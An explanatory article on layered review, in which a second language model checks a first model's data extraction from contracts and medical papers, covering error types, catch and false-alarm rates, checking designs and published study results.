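# Using one AI model to check another's data extraction in large document reviews

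## What is AI document extraction, and why have a second model check it?

AI document extraction means using a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to find specified facts in documents and put them into a table. Organisations that hold thousands of contracts, medical records or research papers often need only a few facts from each one, such as a date, an amount, or whether a certain clause is there. A model can process these documents far faster than people can, but some of its entries will be wrong, and nothing in their appearance distinguishes them from the correct ones.

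A company with 5,000 supplier contracts might need 20 facts from each, such as the supplier's name, the end date, the notice period and the cap on liability. Each fact from each contract is a *field*, so there are 100,000 fields. The *first model* extracts them. People could then compare every field with its contract (a *full manual re-check*), but making 100,000 comparisons would undo much of the saving from using a model. In layered review, a second model, the *checking model*, looks for errors in the first model's output, for instance by extracting the same facts again or by comparing each answer with the contract. It puts a *flag* on every field that a person should look at. Fields without a flag are *accepted fields*, which are used without a human check.

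### What counts as an error

Suppose one of the contracts is for office cleaning. It runs from 1 April 2024 to 31 March 2027, either side can end it with 90 days' notice, and it sets no cap on liability. The first model can go wrong on it in four ways:

- Wrong value: the table gives the end date as 31 March 2026.
- Omission: the notice period is blank, although an annex to the contract states it.
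- Invented value: the table shows a liability cap of £500,000.
- Right value in the wrong field: the start date sits in the end-date column.

A value in the wrong field is easy to overlook, because anyone who searches the contract for that value will find it. People make this mistake too. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) rechecked the numbers in published medical meta-analyses, which combine the results of many trials. One meta-analysis listed 482 patients with heart failure for a trial that had reported 68. The trial had reported 482 as the number of patients who stopped treatment because of toxicity. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports* (Lee, Vaid and colleagues, 2025), a small language model made a similar mistake. When asked for the size of a thyroid tumour,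 it often gave the size of another specimen in the report, such as the whole lobe.

Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025) give the clearest breakdown of errors by type in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*. They ran OpenAI's o3 on five trials of insomnia therapy. Of the fields that had an answer, o3 got about 75% right, put a wrong value in 19% and left 6 or 7% empty. Of the fields that should have stayed empty, it filled 23%.

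Pushing a model to leave fewer fields empty can make this worse. On a larger set of trials, Kataoka and colleagues had GPT-4o work through the fields in groups of four and retry every field it had left empty. It then left empty under 3% of the fields that should have been empty, down from 70%, and got no more of the other fields right. This matters for contracts because many of them lack a given clause.

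A difference in wording or format alone is not an error. "31/03/2027" and "31 March 2027" are the same end date. Counting such differences as errors greatly raises published error rates. In *From API to Action* (Young, Fonseca and Poston, 2026), four models named the brain region stimulated in each of a set of trials. Their answers agreed 48.6% of the time when compared letter by letter, and 93.9% of the time once different names for the same region, such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex", counted as a match. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026), exact matching gave all four models a score of 0% on one field, a research paper's main performance result, although the models had found the right result in about 90% of the papers.

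Exact matching is nearly useless for free text, but matching by meaning requires someone to write rules for it. "04/03/2027" means 4 March in London and 3 April in New York. A notice period of "three months" can end on a different day from one of "90 days", though the two look interchangeable.

### Error rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate

To count a model's errors, researchers need a set of right answers to compare against, called the *reference standard*, which people produce. Sanlier and colleagues started with answers that three reviewers had agreed on for 91 papers. Two people then independently checked every field against the papers, and a third settled their disagreements. Even careful standards have flaws. In Kataoka and colleagues' study, some reference values came from letters to the trials' investigators and were not in the published text. No model could have found them, but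 the misses still counted as model errors.

Three rates describe a layered review. The counts here are invented, to show the arithmetic.

- The *error rate*, p, is the share of all fields that are wrong. If 2,000 of the 100,000 fields are wrong, p is 2%.
- The *catch rate*, s, is the share of wrong fields that the checking model flags. If it flags 1,500 of those 2,000, s is 75%.
- The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct fields that it flags anyway. If it flags 4,900 of the 98,000 correct fields, f is 5%.

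People now look at 6,400 fields instead of 100,000. If they correct every wrong field they see, 500 wrong ones stay in the data, and these are the *remaining errors*. The catch rate, s, is a share of the wrong fields, while the false-alarm rate, f, is a share of the correct fields, which are far more numerous. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore produces more than three times as many flags as a 75% catch rate.

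### The human version

Layered review copies an old practice from medical research. A systematic review gathers all the trials on a question, and its authors must first get the numbers out of each trial report. Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, in *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, set out the two usual ways of doing it. In double extraction, two people extract the data independently and settle their differences by discussion or with the help of a third. In the cheaper method, one person extracts and a second verifies. (Confusingly, the literature calls this "single" extraction, although it takes two people.)

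Buscemi and colleagues tried both methods on 30 trials of melatonin for sleep problems. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate was 17.7% with one extractor and a verifier, and 14.5% with two independent extractors. It also cites a later trial by Li and colleagues, where the rates were 16% and 15%. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) adds that the independent method took 49 minutes longer on average in the melatonin study, and that the study's reference standard was itself one person's extraction, verified by a statistician. A gap of three percentage points measured against that standard is weak evidence for either method. The overall error rate, roughly one item in six or seven with either method, is harder to dismiss.

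Zhu and colleagues then measured how much a second person helps. About a hundred postgraduate students in China each extracted four numbers from each of 20 medical trials, and 43 pairs of them then compared their tables and discussed disagreements. The share of wrong numbers fell from 35.2% before the comparison to 22.4% after it, a reduction of just over a third. But the share of trials with correct numbers assigned to the wrong patient group rose from 10.2% to 12.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the students focused on whether a number was correct and overlooked which group it belonged to.

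These were students reading in a foreign language, so their 35% error rate is probably well above what professionals would produce. Students with previous experience of this work had a lower error rate than those without (28.9% against 39.1%). But Mathes and colleagues report that an earlier study by Horton and colleagues found error rates of around 25% regardless of the extractors' experience.

Published reviews also contain data extraction errors. Xu and colleagues checked 201 systematic reviews of treatment side effects, which contained 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trial entries, against their original sources. They could not reproduce the data for 17.0% of the entries. At least one such entry appeared in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews, even though 83.1% of the reviews reported using two extractors. The 17.0% includes "ambiguous" entries that Xu and colleagues could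 not trace to any source and that may have been right. Without those, the figure is about 12%.

The errors had a modest effect on the conclusions. Of the 288 meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues could recompute, 10 changed direction and 19 gained or lost statistical significance. But a meta-analysis pools many numbers, so one wrong number has less effect on the result. When a wrong field causes a company to miss a notice date, there are no other numbers to offset the error.

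People do sometimes extract data well. Lee and colleagues' two reviewers answered 12 questions on each of 84 pathology reports and agreed on 999 of the 1,008 answers. People make few errors when the reports are short and the questions are plain, and so do models.

### How often a single model is wrong

In the 2025 and 2026 studies, error rates ranged from zero to about 40%, depending mostly on the type of information being extracted. Text answers in the table are scored by meaning rather than exact wording.

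| Study | Models | Documents | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues | o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick (average) | 67 entries in a trial registry | Two yes/no fields: 1.1% and 3.4%; brain region: 4.5%; type of stimulation: 6.3% |
| Sanlier and colleagues | GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Sonar Pro | 91 research papers, 22 fields each | 16.6% to 19.5% |
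| Kataoka and colleagues | o3 | 5 insomnia trials | Text: 18.3%; numbers: 25.8% |
| Kataoka and colleagues | GPT-4o | The same 5 trials | Text: 31.2%; numbers: 39.6% |
| Kataoka and colleagues | GPT-4o | 10 psoriasis trials with few empty fields | All fields at once: 15.6%; in groups of four: 3.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | FastChat-T5, a small model run on hospital computers | 84 pathology reports | Spread to lymph vessels: 0%; tumour size: 16% to 18%; all 12 questions: 11% |

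Yes/no fields appear most accurate, but their scores can be inflated when one answer is much more common than the other. Nearly every trial in Young and colleagues' set used a non-invasive method, so a program that always answered "non-invasive" would have scored about 98%. All four models got the only invasive trial wrong. A contract field such as "does the supplier accept unlimited liability?" may well follow the same pattern, with the answer almost always no and the rare yes being the one the company most needs to find.

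Results for numbers are less consistent. Both models in Kataoka and colleagues' study were weakest at extracting them, but o4-mini-high and Claude Sonnet 4 matched all 19 session lengths that Young and colleagues' expert recorded.

Among strong models, the choice of model seems to matter less than one might expect. Sanlier and colleagues' four models scored within three percentage points of each other. They also did much worse than the older models in Young and colleagues' study, most likely because their task was harder. They had to read whole papers instead of short registry descriptions, and fill in fields that called for judgement about a study's methods.

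All of these documents are medical, and newer models may do better than the ones in the table. The 2% error rate for the supplier contracts is therefore an assumption, and a fairly optimistic one on this evidence.

### Why 2% is a lot

Even 2% per field adds up over a document. If errors strike fields independently, the chance that all 20 fields of a contract are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. The other 33% of contracts, some 1,660 of the 5,000, contain at least one error. In general, with n fields per document, the share of documents with an error is

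1 − (1 − p)^n

With 20 fields, an error rate of 1% spoils 18% of the contracts, 5% spoils 64% and 10% spoils 88%.

The 33% estimate for the contracts assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Errors tend to cluster because a bad scan or an odd template can ruin many fields in one contract. The 2,000 wrong fields could affect as many as 2,000 contracts (40%) if each had only one, or as few as 100 (2%) if every field in them were wrong. Xu and colleagues' data suggest some clustering among human errors. Their meta-analyses had an average of between 12 and 13 trials. If 17% of entries were wrong at random, about 90% of meta-analyses that size would contain at least one error, but the actual figure was 66.8%. Part of the gap comes from the meta-analyses being of unequal size, but the 33% estimate is still more likely to be too high than too low.

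Whether or not the errors are bunched together, the company doesn't know which contracts contain them. If its staff pick 500 contracts at random and check every field, they make 10,000 comparisons and can expect to find about 200 of the 2,000 errors. At the invented rates from earlier, following the checking model's flags would take 6,400 comparisons and find 1,500 errors. This is the reason to use a second model, but it depends on a catch rate that nobody has yet measured on these contracts.

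## How does a second model check the first?

Another of the 5,000 contracts is for catering. The main text lets either side end it with 30 days' notice, but an amendment signed two years later raises this to 60. The first model returns 30. If the company relies on the table and gives 30 days' notice, the notice will be 30 days too short.

This error is hard to catch because the number 30 appears in the contract, beside the words "days' notice", and 30 days is an ordinary notice period. A second model can check the first in five main ways, and whether it catches this error depends mostly on what it gets to read.

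### Common form and quotations

Before a program can compare two answers, it has to convert them to a common form, a step known as normalisation. In a Microsoft blog post, *Maximizing Data Extraction Precision with Dual LLMs Integration and Human-in-the-Loop*, PeterTHLee (2024) prompts the model to write every date as year, month, day, and to return an empty string or a zero when it can't find a value. Returning a zero is a bad idea for contracts, because a liability cap of £0 means the supplier owes nothing, while a missing cap means there is no limit on what it owes.

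Units need the same care. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites*, had two models read the records of a satellite vibration test and fill in 76 fields, which then controlled a numerical analysis. Their program rejects any number without a unit rather than assuming one. The same rule would reject a notice period of "2", which could mean weeks or months. Converting units also caused rounding errors. A limit of 65 g, converted to metres per second squared and back, came out as 65.005 g. Three of 20 extractions differed from the reference result only because of such rounding, until Wu and colleagues made the program keep no more precision than the source had.

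The other preparation is to make the first model return, with each value, the sentence it came from and that sentence's location. An ordinary program can then search the document for the sentence. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports this check for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals, of which 90.12% matched letter for letter. Some of the rest failed only because of how the database stored quotation marks. Strict matching also discards correct answers. Of the 61 fields that Wu and colleagues' strictest quotation check blanked, 53 had been correct, and the usual fault was a shortened or incomplete quotation. They later let a quotation with an ellipsis pass if every fragment appeared in the records in the right order.

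A match proves that the quoted sentence exists in the source. *TASCopilot* (2026), a research assistant for neutron-scattering papers, leaves a person to judge whether the sentence supports the value. In the vibration study, one model extracted 65 g as the level at which the test must abort. The figure appears in the records, but as a limit on the structure's response, so the basic quotation check passed it. Only an extra rule requiring the quoted sentence to contain a word for aborting removed the error.

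Other systems guard against the same mistake by checking the label along with the number. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) looks for an invoice amount near an expected label such as "Total:". *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (2026) runs a separate check for real numbers that a model has attached to an invented financial measure.

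The catering contract passes all of these checks even though the clause is out of date. The quotation is genuine, the label is right and the value matches.

Quotations are still useful because they make human checking faster. *From archive to resource* (2026), which extracted data from old study reports at Bayer and Roche, gave each value with its source text, page number and section name. Reviewers had less searching to do and could tell whether the model had looked in the wrong section or misread the right one, which are errors that need different fixes.

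### The five designs

The table assumes that each contract fits into one model call, so the first extraction takes 5,000 calls. The last column shows the number of additional calls.

| Design | The checking model is given | It returns | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second extraction | The contract and the list of 20 fields | Its own 20 answers | 5,000 |
| Review against the source | The contract and the first model's answers | A verdict or score for each field, often with a correction | 5,000, or 100,000 if each field gets its own call |
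| Exchange after a disagreement | The contract and the other model's answer to each disputed field | A decision to keep or change its own answer | 5,000 for a second extraction, then up to 10,000 |
| Checks across the table | The finished table, without the contracts | A list of anomalies | None, if a program applies the rules |
| Reading for gaps | The contract, and then the table | Facts in the contract that the table lacks | 5,000 if one call does everything; 105,000 if each field gets its own comparison |

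### A second extraction

In a post, PeterTHLee describes the simplest version. GPT-4o extracts a fixed list of fields from a document, and a second Microsoft service extracts the same fields separately. A program compares the two sets of answers and marks each mismatch in red. A person then looks at the page and either picks one of the two values or types in a third. PeterTHLee says this can bring accuracy to nearly 100% but gives no figures to support that.

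Wrong, missing and invented values all show up as mismatches unless the second model makes the same mistake. If it returns 60 for the catering contract, the field goes to a person. If it also stops at the main text and returns 30, the two answers agree and the company accepts the wrong value. A later section covers how often models fail together.

Rerunning the first model is a poor substitute for using a different one. When Wu and colleagues repeated an extraction with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model gave the same value in all 76 fields on each of four inputs, including the fields it had got wrong.

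### A review against the source

Here the checking model sees the first model's answers and judges them. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, describe such a system for contracts at the software company Box. Their grading model receives all of the first model's inputs, plus its answers. For each field it returns a score between 0 and 1, and a corrected value where it finds an error. The grading model's values matched the reference standard more often than the first model's did. Han and Jalagam say this is because judging a proposed answer is easier than finding one from scratch.

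This design can catch a wrong value, an invented value or a value in the wrong field, but only if the checking model receives the relevant text. To save money, a company might send only the sentence that the first model quoted. For the catering contract, that sentence gives 30 days, so the checking model will rightly confirm it. The omission can be harder to notice in Box's system, where a ranking step before extraction picks out the parts of a long contract most likely to hold the answers. If that step drops the amendment, the grading model works from the same incomplete text as the first model, and neither can find the 60.

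A checking model that has both an old document and its replacement must still work out which one is in force. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 24 answers that cited internet technical standards after newer ones had replaced them. Shah and colleagues gave each model the answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but removed any sentence that stated the replacement. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each detected the replacement in 23 of the 24 answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17. The researchers then added a line from an incomplete register of replacements, which wrongly listed the old standard as "in force". With that line added, Gemini detected the replacement in 1 answer, and GPT-5.5 and Claude in 9 each.

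Many companies keep a register of contract amendments, but giving it to the checking model could do more harm than good if it has gaps. For these three models, presenting the line as an unverified note, or warning that the register was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches but also brought back false alarms. The experiment dealt with whole documents that others had replaced, and an amendment that changes one number in one clause may be harder to spot.

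The first model's answer can mislead a checking model in a similar way. Shah and colleagues cite work by Kapetanovic and colleagues in which models shifted their scores towards earlier scores they had seen, even when told to disregard them. They also cite a study in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so this doesn't always happen. Hiding the first answer avoids the problem but gives up the advantage that Han and Jalagam describe. A compromise is to have the checking model read the source and give its own answer before it sees the first model's.

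### An exchange after a disagreement

This design starts with the second model extracting the same data. Where the two models' answers differ, each model receives the other's value and quotation, then keeps or changes its own answer. If they now agree, the program accepts the value, and if they don't, a person decides.

Suppose the first model extracts 30 from the catering contract, and the second extracts 60 and quotes the amendment. The first model may read the quotation and correctly switch to 60, so nobody has to check the field. But the second model might instead switch to 30, because a sentence in the main text clearly supports it. The models would then agree on the wrong number, and it would be used without review. If they had not exchanged answers, a person would have checked the field.

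An exchange between the models covers only the fields on which they already disagree, so it can't find an error that a plain comparison would miss. It helps by reducing the number of flags, but some of the flags it removes may be on real errors.

Wu and colleagues tried roughly half of such an exchange. Each of their two models reviewed the other's output and flagged errors, but neither then revised its answers. In its reviews, Qwen-plus kept recommending the 65 g abort limit that it had wrongly included in its own extraction. The other model had correctly left the field empty, and in a full exchange it would have had to keep the field empty despite that feedback.

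Some pipelines use a third model to settle disagreements between the first two. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, had two models extract data from 429 studies. They disagreed on at least one field in 405 of them, which suggests that with many fields per document, nearly every document will need a second round. A third model settled 1,545 disputed labels under a rule that changed any "yes" without an excerpt copied from the study to a "no". This happened 347 times. The rule guards against invented values, but it will also discard some correct answers.

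### Checks across the table

Some errors are visible in the extracted data without opening the contracts. An end date can't come before a start date. The same contract shouldn't appear twice under slightly different supplier names. If one notice period is recorded as 3 days and hundreds of others as 90 days, the 3 probably meant three months.

These checks work best where the documents contain arithmetic. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses government budget tables, in which the columns must add up to the reported totals, so a failed sum also helps locate the error. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* applies the same idea to invoices, where line items must add up to the subtotal and the invoice date must come before the due date. Contracts have fewer totals, though annual fees should add up to the contract value if the table holds both.

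Plausibility rules can catch an error that two models share, because the rules don't depend on how a model reads the text. In the vibration study, one model copied accelerations in metres per second squared and labelled them g, which made every level almost ten times too high. The result failed Wu and colleagues' plausibility rules and didn't match files exported from the measuring equipment. A company could similarly compare extracted fees with what it has paid each supplier.

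A program can apply most of these rules at almost no cost, but finding near-duplicates and contradictions usually requires a model. In *GUIDE*, Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues (2026) extracted working rules from companies' guideline documents. They first used a similarity measure to find similarly worded rules, then a language classifier to decide whether two rules repeated or contradicted each other.

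None of this helps with a wrong value that looks normal. A 30-day notice period passes every rule a sensible person would write.

### A reading for gaps

A model that checks the values in a table one by one is unlikely to catch values that were left out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes that AI systems write after medical consultations. They removed a single fact from a note and gave a model the note and the transcript. The models were good at spotting added or altered facts but little better than chance at spotting missing ones. Asking the models to look for omissions, rewording the prompt and taking several votes didn't produce a usable check.

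Splitting the task into two steps helped, but most omissions still went undetected. The model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether the note contains each one. Fox and colleagues think this works because a question like "does the note record the penicillin allergy?" gives the model something specific to look for, unlike "is anything missing?" They built one version that checks each fact separately and another that does everything in a single call, which costs roughly a tenth as much per note.

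Omissions are easier to spot in an extraction table than in a medical note, because every field has its own cell and a missing fact leaves that cell empty. *AbsenceBench* (2025), an earlier test of whether models notice deleted text, found that they did much better when a placeholder marked each deletion. A checking model can search the contract for the fact missing from each empty cell. But a field that holds a list, such as all the services a supplier provides, can lack an item without being empty. Similarly, the catering contract's notice cell is filled in, but the amendment is missing.

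To find a value missing from the table, the checking model should list every statement about notice in the contract and its amendments before it sees the table. Here it would find two, 30 days in the main text and 60 in the amendment. It would then compare both with the table, see that the 60 days are unaccounted for, and flag the field. The instruction has to ask for every statement, because a model asked for "the notice period" may well return only one number. Asking for every statement also causes more false alarms, because contracts mention notice of price rises, notice of breach and the address for notices.

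A company could also try to prevent the error by updating the contract before questioning the model about it. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) includes a method that extracts the amendments and merges them into the master contract. But the merging can also go wrong. Shah and colleagues cite a study by Prior and colleagues in which models merged amendments into statutes and got the text exactly right 50% of the time for single amendments and 21% for chains of amendments.

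### Which fields go to a person

After the checks have run, a program accepts each field, sends it to a person for a quick check against the quotation, or requests a full review, in which the person reads the contract. A quick check is enough to catch most wrong values. For the catering contract, it would miss the error if the screen showed only the first model's answer and quotation, because the answer, 30, matches the quoted "30 days' notice". The person needs to see both models' quotations or the whole file.

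In Dalmia and colleagues' system, a model rates each extracted rule from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as clarity and completeness, and the lowest rating determines what happens to the rule. The system accepts the rule if its lowest rating is 4 or 5, sends it to a person if it is 2 or 3, and rejects it if it is 1. This is stricter than using the average, since a rule with four 5s and a 2 averages 4.4 but still goes to a person. Anything the model inferred rather than found in the text also goes to a person, whatever its ratings. In their trial, the system accepted 71.4% of the rules and sent the rest to people.

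The type of field can also determine which values people check. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports on endometriosis, found that a model was right on 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers, and that simple rules could detect most of its errors in those fields. On fields that needed interpretation, it was right about 80% of the time or less, and its errors looked well formed. The study recommends that people check every interpretive field and only the exceptions among the others. Under that policy, people probably wouldn't check the catering contract's notice period, because it is a plain number.

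When the checks contradict each other, the system needs a rule for that as well. Wu and colleagues compared three:

- Lenient: accept a field if either its quotation passes or the second model agrees.
- Consensus: accept it only if the second model agrees, with outside records settling disagreements where they exist.
- Strict: accept it only if neither check fails.

They planted 16 errors in fields that the analysis used. Without the measurement files, the lenient rule missed two of them. Both were omissions with genuine quotations, and only the second model had disagreed. The strict rule caught all 16 but also stopped 4 of 23 correct extractions because their quotations were faulty. The consensus rule caught all 16 and stopped no correct extractions. This was a single test campaign with few real errors, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the rule would perform on contracts. The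 lenient rule's weakness does apply to contracts, however. If the second model returns 60 for the catering contract, the lenient rule still accepts 30 because the quotation passes.

Wu and colleagues also treated fields differently according to their use. A doubtful value stopped the analysis only if the analysis needed it; otherwise, it was only flagged. A company might likewise insist on a full review of notice periods and liability caps but check suppliers' postal addresses less strictly.

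### A pipeline in practice: the UCR archive audit

The UCR archive is a collection of 128 datasets that researchers use to compare methods for classifying time series, such as heart traces or electricity readings. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced every dataset to its origin to see whether the archive's tasks resemble real problems. One set of recordings came from an experiment on whether airway pressure could reveal that a pig was bleeding, but the archive's task is to identify which of 52 pigs produced the recording.

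For each dataset the audit filled six fields: the source publication, the task of the original study, what the order of the data represents (time or, say, wavelength), where the archive's labels came from, who divided the data into training and test sets, and whether the test set overlaps with the training set. Four of the six take a value from a fixed list, which makes answers easy to compare. The work went through five stages:

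1. A script copied basic facts, such as the number of classes, from the archive's web page.
2. A drafting agent (a model that can open files and run programs) read the source publication and filled in the fields. It had to quote the decisive sentence with its location, and the protocol barred it from using prior knowledge. Where the source was silent, it had to say what was missing.
3. A second agent reviewed the draft under separate instructions. It read every listed reference before it looked at the draft. It then marked each decisive claim as confirmed with a quotation, misquoted, not found, contradicted, or omitted by the draft.
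4. Two more agents, Claude Opus and GPT Astra, independently worked out every verdict again from the finished records, and a third agent reconciled their answers.
5. The authors decided every verdict on which the agents disagreed or the reconciling agent had low confidence. For contested datasets they reread the sources themselves.

Each value also had a tag showing the kind of evidence behind it, such as a passage in a source, a calculation on the data or an inference. The tags let a reviewer see immediately which answers relied on interpretation.

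The third stage is the best part of the design because the reviewing agent forms its view of the sources before the draft can influence it, and the "omitted by draft" label makes it look for gaps as well as errors. The fourth stage is weaker because its two agents worked from the audit's own records rather than the original publications, so a mistake that survived the review would reach both of them. Where a record had no information about a value, they kept the existing one.

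The review can also miss documents that the draft leaves out, because the reviewing agent reads the references that the draft lists. This matters for contracts. If a draft on the catering contract listed only the main agreement, a reviewer following this protocol might never open the amendment.

Swelam and colleagues' description of the protocol doesn't include the number of disagreements or the errors found at each stage, so readers can't tell which stages were worth the effort.

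### People first, model second

A model can also check data that people have extracted. For *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) collected 2,507 comparisons between AI and other methods of scientific analysis from 268 papers. People did all the extraction, and GPT-4 then checked it. The model mapped each paper's tables and results sections, listed the comparisons in them and gathered the evidence for each. It then checked the recorded numbers against the paper and marked each human entry "agree" or "disagree". A person settled every disagreement.

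Manso and colleagues chose this order to avoid automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests. Someone who has already read the paper and written down a number can more easily reject a wrong correction than someone who sees the model's answer first. As with the UCR audit, the description of the method doesn't say how many errors the model found.

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked the data that people had extracted for a scoping review, a broad survey of the research on a topic. It found no major errors and few minor ones. It also proposed 38 extra excerpts for the fields on key findings, of which 8 seemed potentially useful. Four further proposals didn't belong, and two of those came from other documents.

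Reviewing the supplier contracts in this order would require people to fill in all 100,000 fields before the model starts. This can make careful human work more accurate, but it doesn't reduce the amount of that work.

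## How many of the first model's errors does a second model find?

Few studies of data extraction report a catch rate. They usually report how often two models agreed, and how accurate the answers were when they agreed and when they disagreed. When the second model repeats the extraction, those figures are enough to calculate the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Other designs are harder to judge because many tests gave the checking model a task other than comparing extracted fields with a contract.

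### Two separate extractions

*Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan et al., 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo with Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of early 2024. Each model extracted 23 facts from each medical trial report. On the 17 reports kept back for testing, the models gave the same answer in 342 of 391 cases, and 94% of these shared answers were right. In the other 49 cases, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 50%.

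Suppose GPT-4-turbo is the first model and every disagreement puts a flag on the field. Multiplying the counts by the accuracies gives roughly these numbers:

| GPT-4-turbo's answer | Models agree (accepted) | Models disagree (flagged) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 321 | 20 | 341 |
| Wrong | 21 | 29 | 50 |

The comparison flags 29 of the 50 wrong answers (a catch rate of 58%) and 20 of the 341 right ones (a false-alarm rate of 6%). With Claude 3 Opus as the first model, the rates are about 54% and 7%.

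The 94% accuracy among accepted answers makes the method look better at catching errors than it is. GPT-4-turbo was already right in 87% of cases before the comparison, and about two in five of its errors still got through. A catch rate of 58% would leave 840 of the 2,000 wrong fields in the supplier contracts in use.

That number is very rough. It is based on only 50 errors, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 71%. The models are also old, and GPT-4-turbo made errors at six times the rate assumed for the contracts. A better first model makes fewer errors, but a second model may not catch the same share of them. In an orthopaedic test, *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were both wrong on the same 3.9% of fields. That isn't far below the roughly 5% that Khan and colleagues' models both got wrong.

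Results on a pilot set can also make the method look better than it is. On the five publications that Khan and colleagues used to develop their prompts, the models agreed on 96% of answers, and 1% of those shared answers were wrong. On new publications, 6% of the shared answers were wrong. A company that tunes its prompts on 50 contracts and then measures its error rate on the same 50 should expect a higher rate on new contracts.

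Khan and colleagues also had the models exchange responses when they disagreed. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed answers, and 76% of these were right. If people checked the remaining disagreements and made no mistakes, the exchange would reduce the number of answers they check from 49 to 24, but increase the number of errors left from 21 to about 27.

About one in four of the answers that the exchange released from checking was wrong, compared with about one in eight across GPT-4-turbo's whole table. The exchange therefore saved work on the fields that most needed checking, which makes it a poor choice where errors have serious consequences.

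### Four models instead of two

If two models miss the same error, a third or fourth might still give a different answer. Sanlier and colleagues measured the effect of accepting only unanimous answers from four models that each extracted 22 fields from 91 research papers. All four models agreed on 910 of 1,994 fields. Of these unanimous answers, 14.2% were wrong when judged by exact matching and 4.7% when judged by meaning.

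The 4.7% figure is the better estimate of real errors because 86 of the 129 unanimous answers that did not exactly match the reference standard differed from it only in wording.

The published totals also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. Claude Opus 4.5 was right in meaning on 83.4% of its 2,002 answers, which leaves about 332 wrong. Only 43 wrong answers were unanimous, so comparing Claude with the other three models would have flagged the remaining 289 or so, a catch rate of 87%. But Claude also gave about 1,670 right answers, and only 867 of those were unanimous. The comparison would have flagged the other 800, a false-alarm rate of 48%. The same sums for the other three models give catch rates of 88% to 89% and false-alarm rates of 46% to 47%. (These estimates ignore eight fields that Sanlier and colleagues left out because every model returned "not reported".)

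With Claude's rates, the supplier contracts would have only 260 remaining errors, but people would have to check nearly 49,000 fields.

Much of that false-alarm rate comes from the comparison method. The program expanded standard abbreviations and removed number formatting, then treated any other difference as a disagreement. People judged meaning only later, when scoring the answers. All four models gave different answers on 345 fields, but in 96.2% of those cases at least one answer matched the reference standard in meaning. A program that compared meanings would raise fewer false alarms. It would probably catch fewer errors too, because it would no longer flag cases where both models gave the same wrong answer in different words.

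Agreement between the models was a much stronger sign of a correct answer on some fields than on others. Before the analysis, Sanlier and colleagues sorted the 22 fields by difficulty, from facts a model could copy to judgements about a study's methods. The table counts only exact matches as correct, so it understates accuracy.

| Difficulty | Unanimous answers | Accuracy when all four agreed | Accuracy when three of four agreed |
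|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 524 | 96.6% | 83.5% |
| Medium | 365 | 73.2% | 56.8% |
| High | 21 | 38.1% | 16.7% |

The hardest fields produced few of the unanimous mismatches, despite looking alarming here, because the models hardly ever agreed on them. Medium-difficulty fields accounted for 98 of the 129. They were easy enough for the models to agree on but hard enough for them all to be wrong. In the supplier contracts, a notice period that depends on the type of service might belong in this group, unlike an end date stated on the first page.

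Sanlier and colleagues also calculated kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the four models together, the average kappa across fields was 0.376. Adding the expert answers as a fifth set lowered it to 0.304. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.526 to 0.582, higher than between any model and the experts.

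Some of that gap comes from differences in label format. For the type of AI a paper used, kappa among the models was 0.864. Adding the experts' answers lowered it sharply because the experts had written the categories in a different format. The kappa figures are therefore evidence that models share errors, but they make shared errors look more common than they are.

### The 59% saving

Sanlier and colleagues then simulated several ways of dividing the work between models and people. The one they favour for saving effort accepts unanimous answers, sends fields on which three models agree for a quick check, and sends the rest for full review. They estimate that this cuts human effort by 59%.

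The study assumed that a full review takes 1 unit of effort, a quick check 0.20 and an automatic acceptance 0, but did not time anyone. On these assumptions, the 330 quick checks take 66 units and the 754 full reviews take 754, a total of 820 compared with 1,994 for fully reviewing everything.

The saving depends little on how long a quick check is assumed to take. If it took half as long as a full review, the saving would still be 54%. Most of the estimated 59% saving comes from not reviewing the 910 unanimous fields, 43 of which were wrong in meaning. The estimate covers only effort, so it leaves out errors that a hurried reviewer might miss in a quick check.

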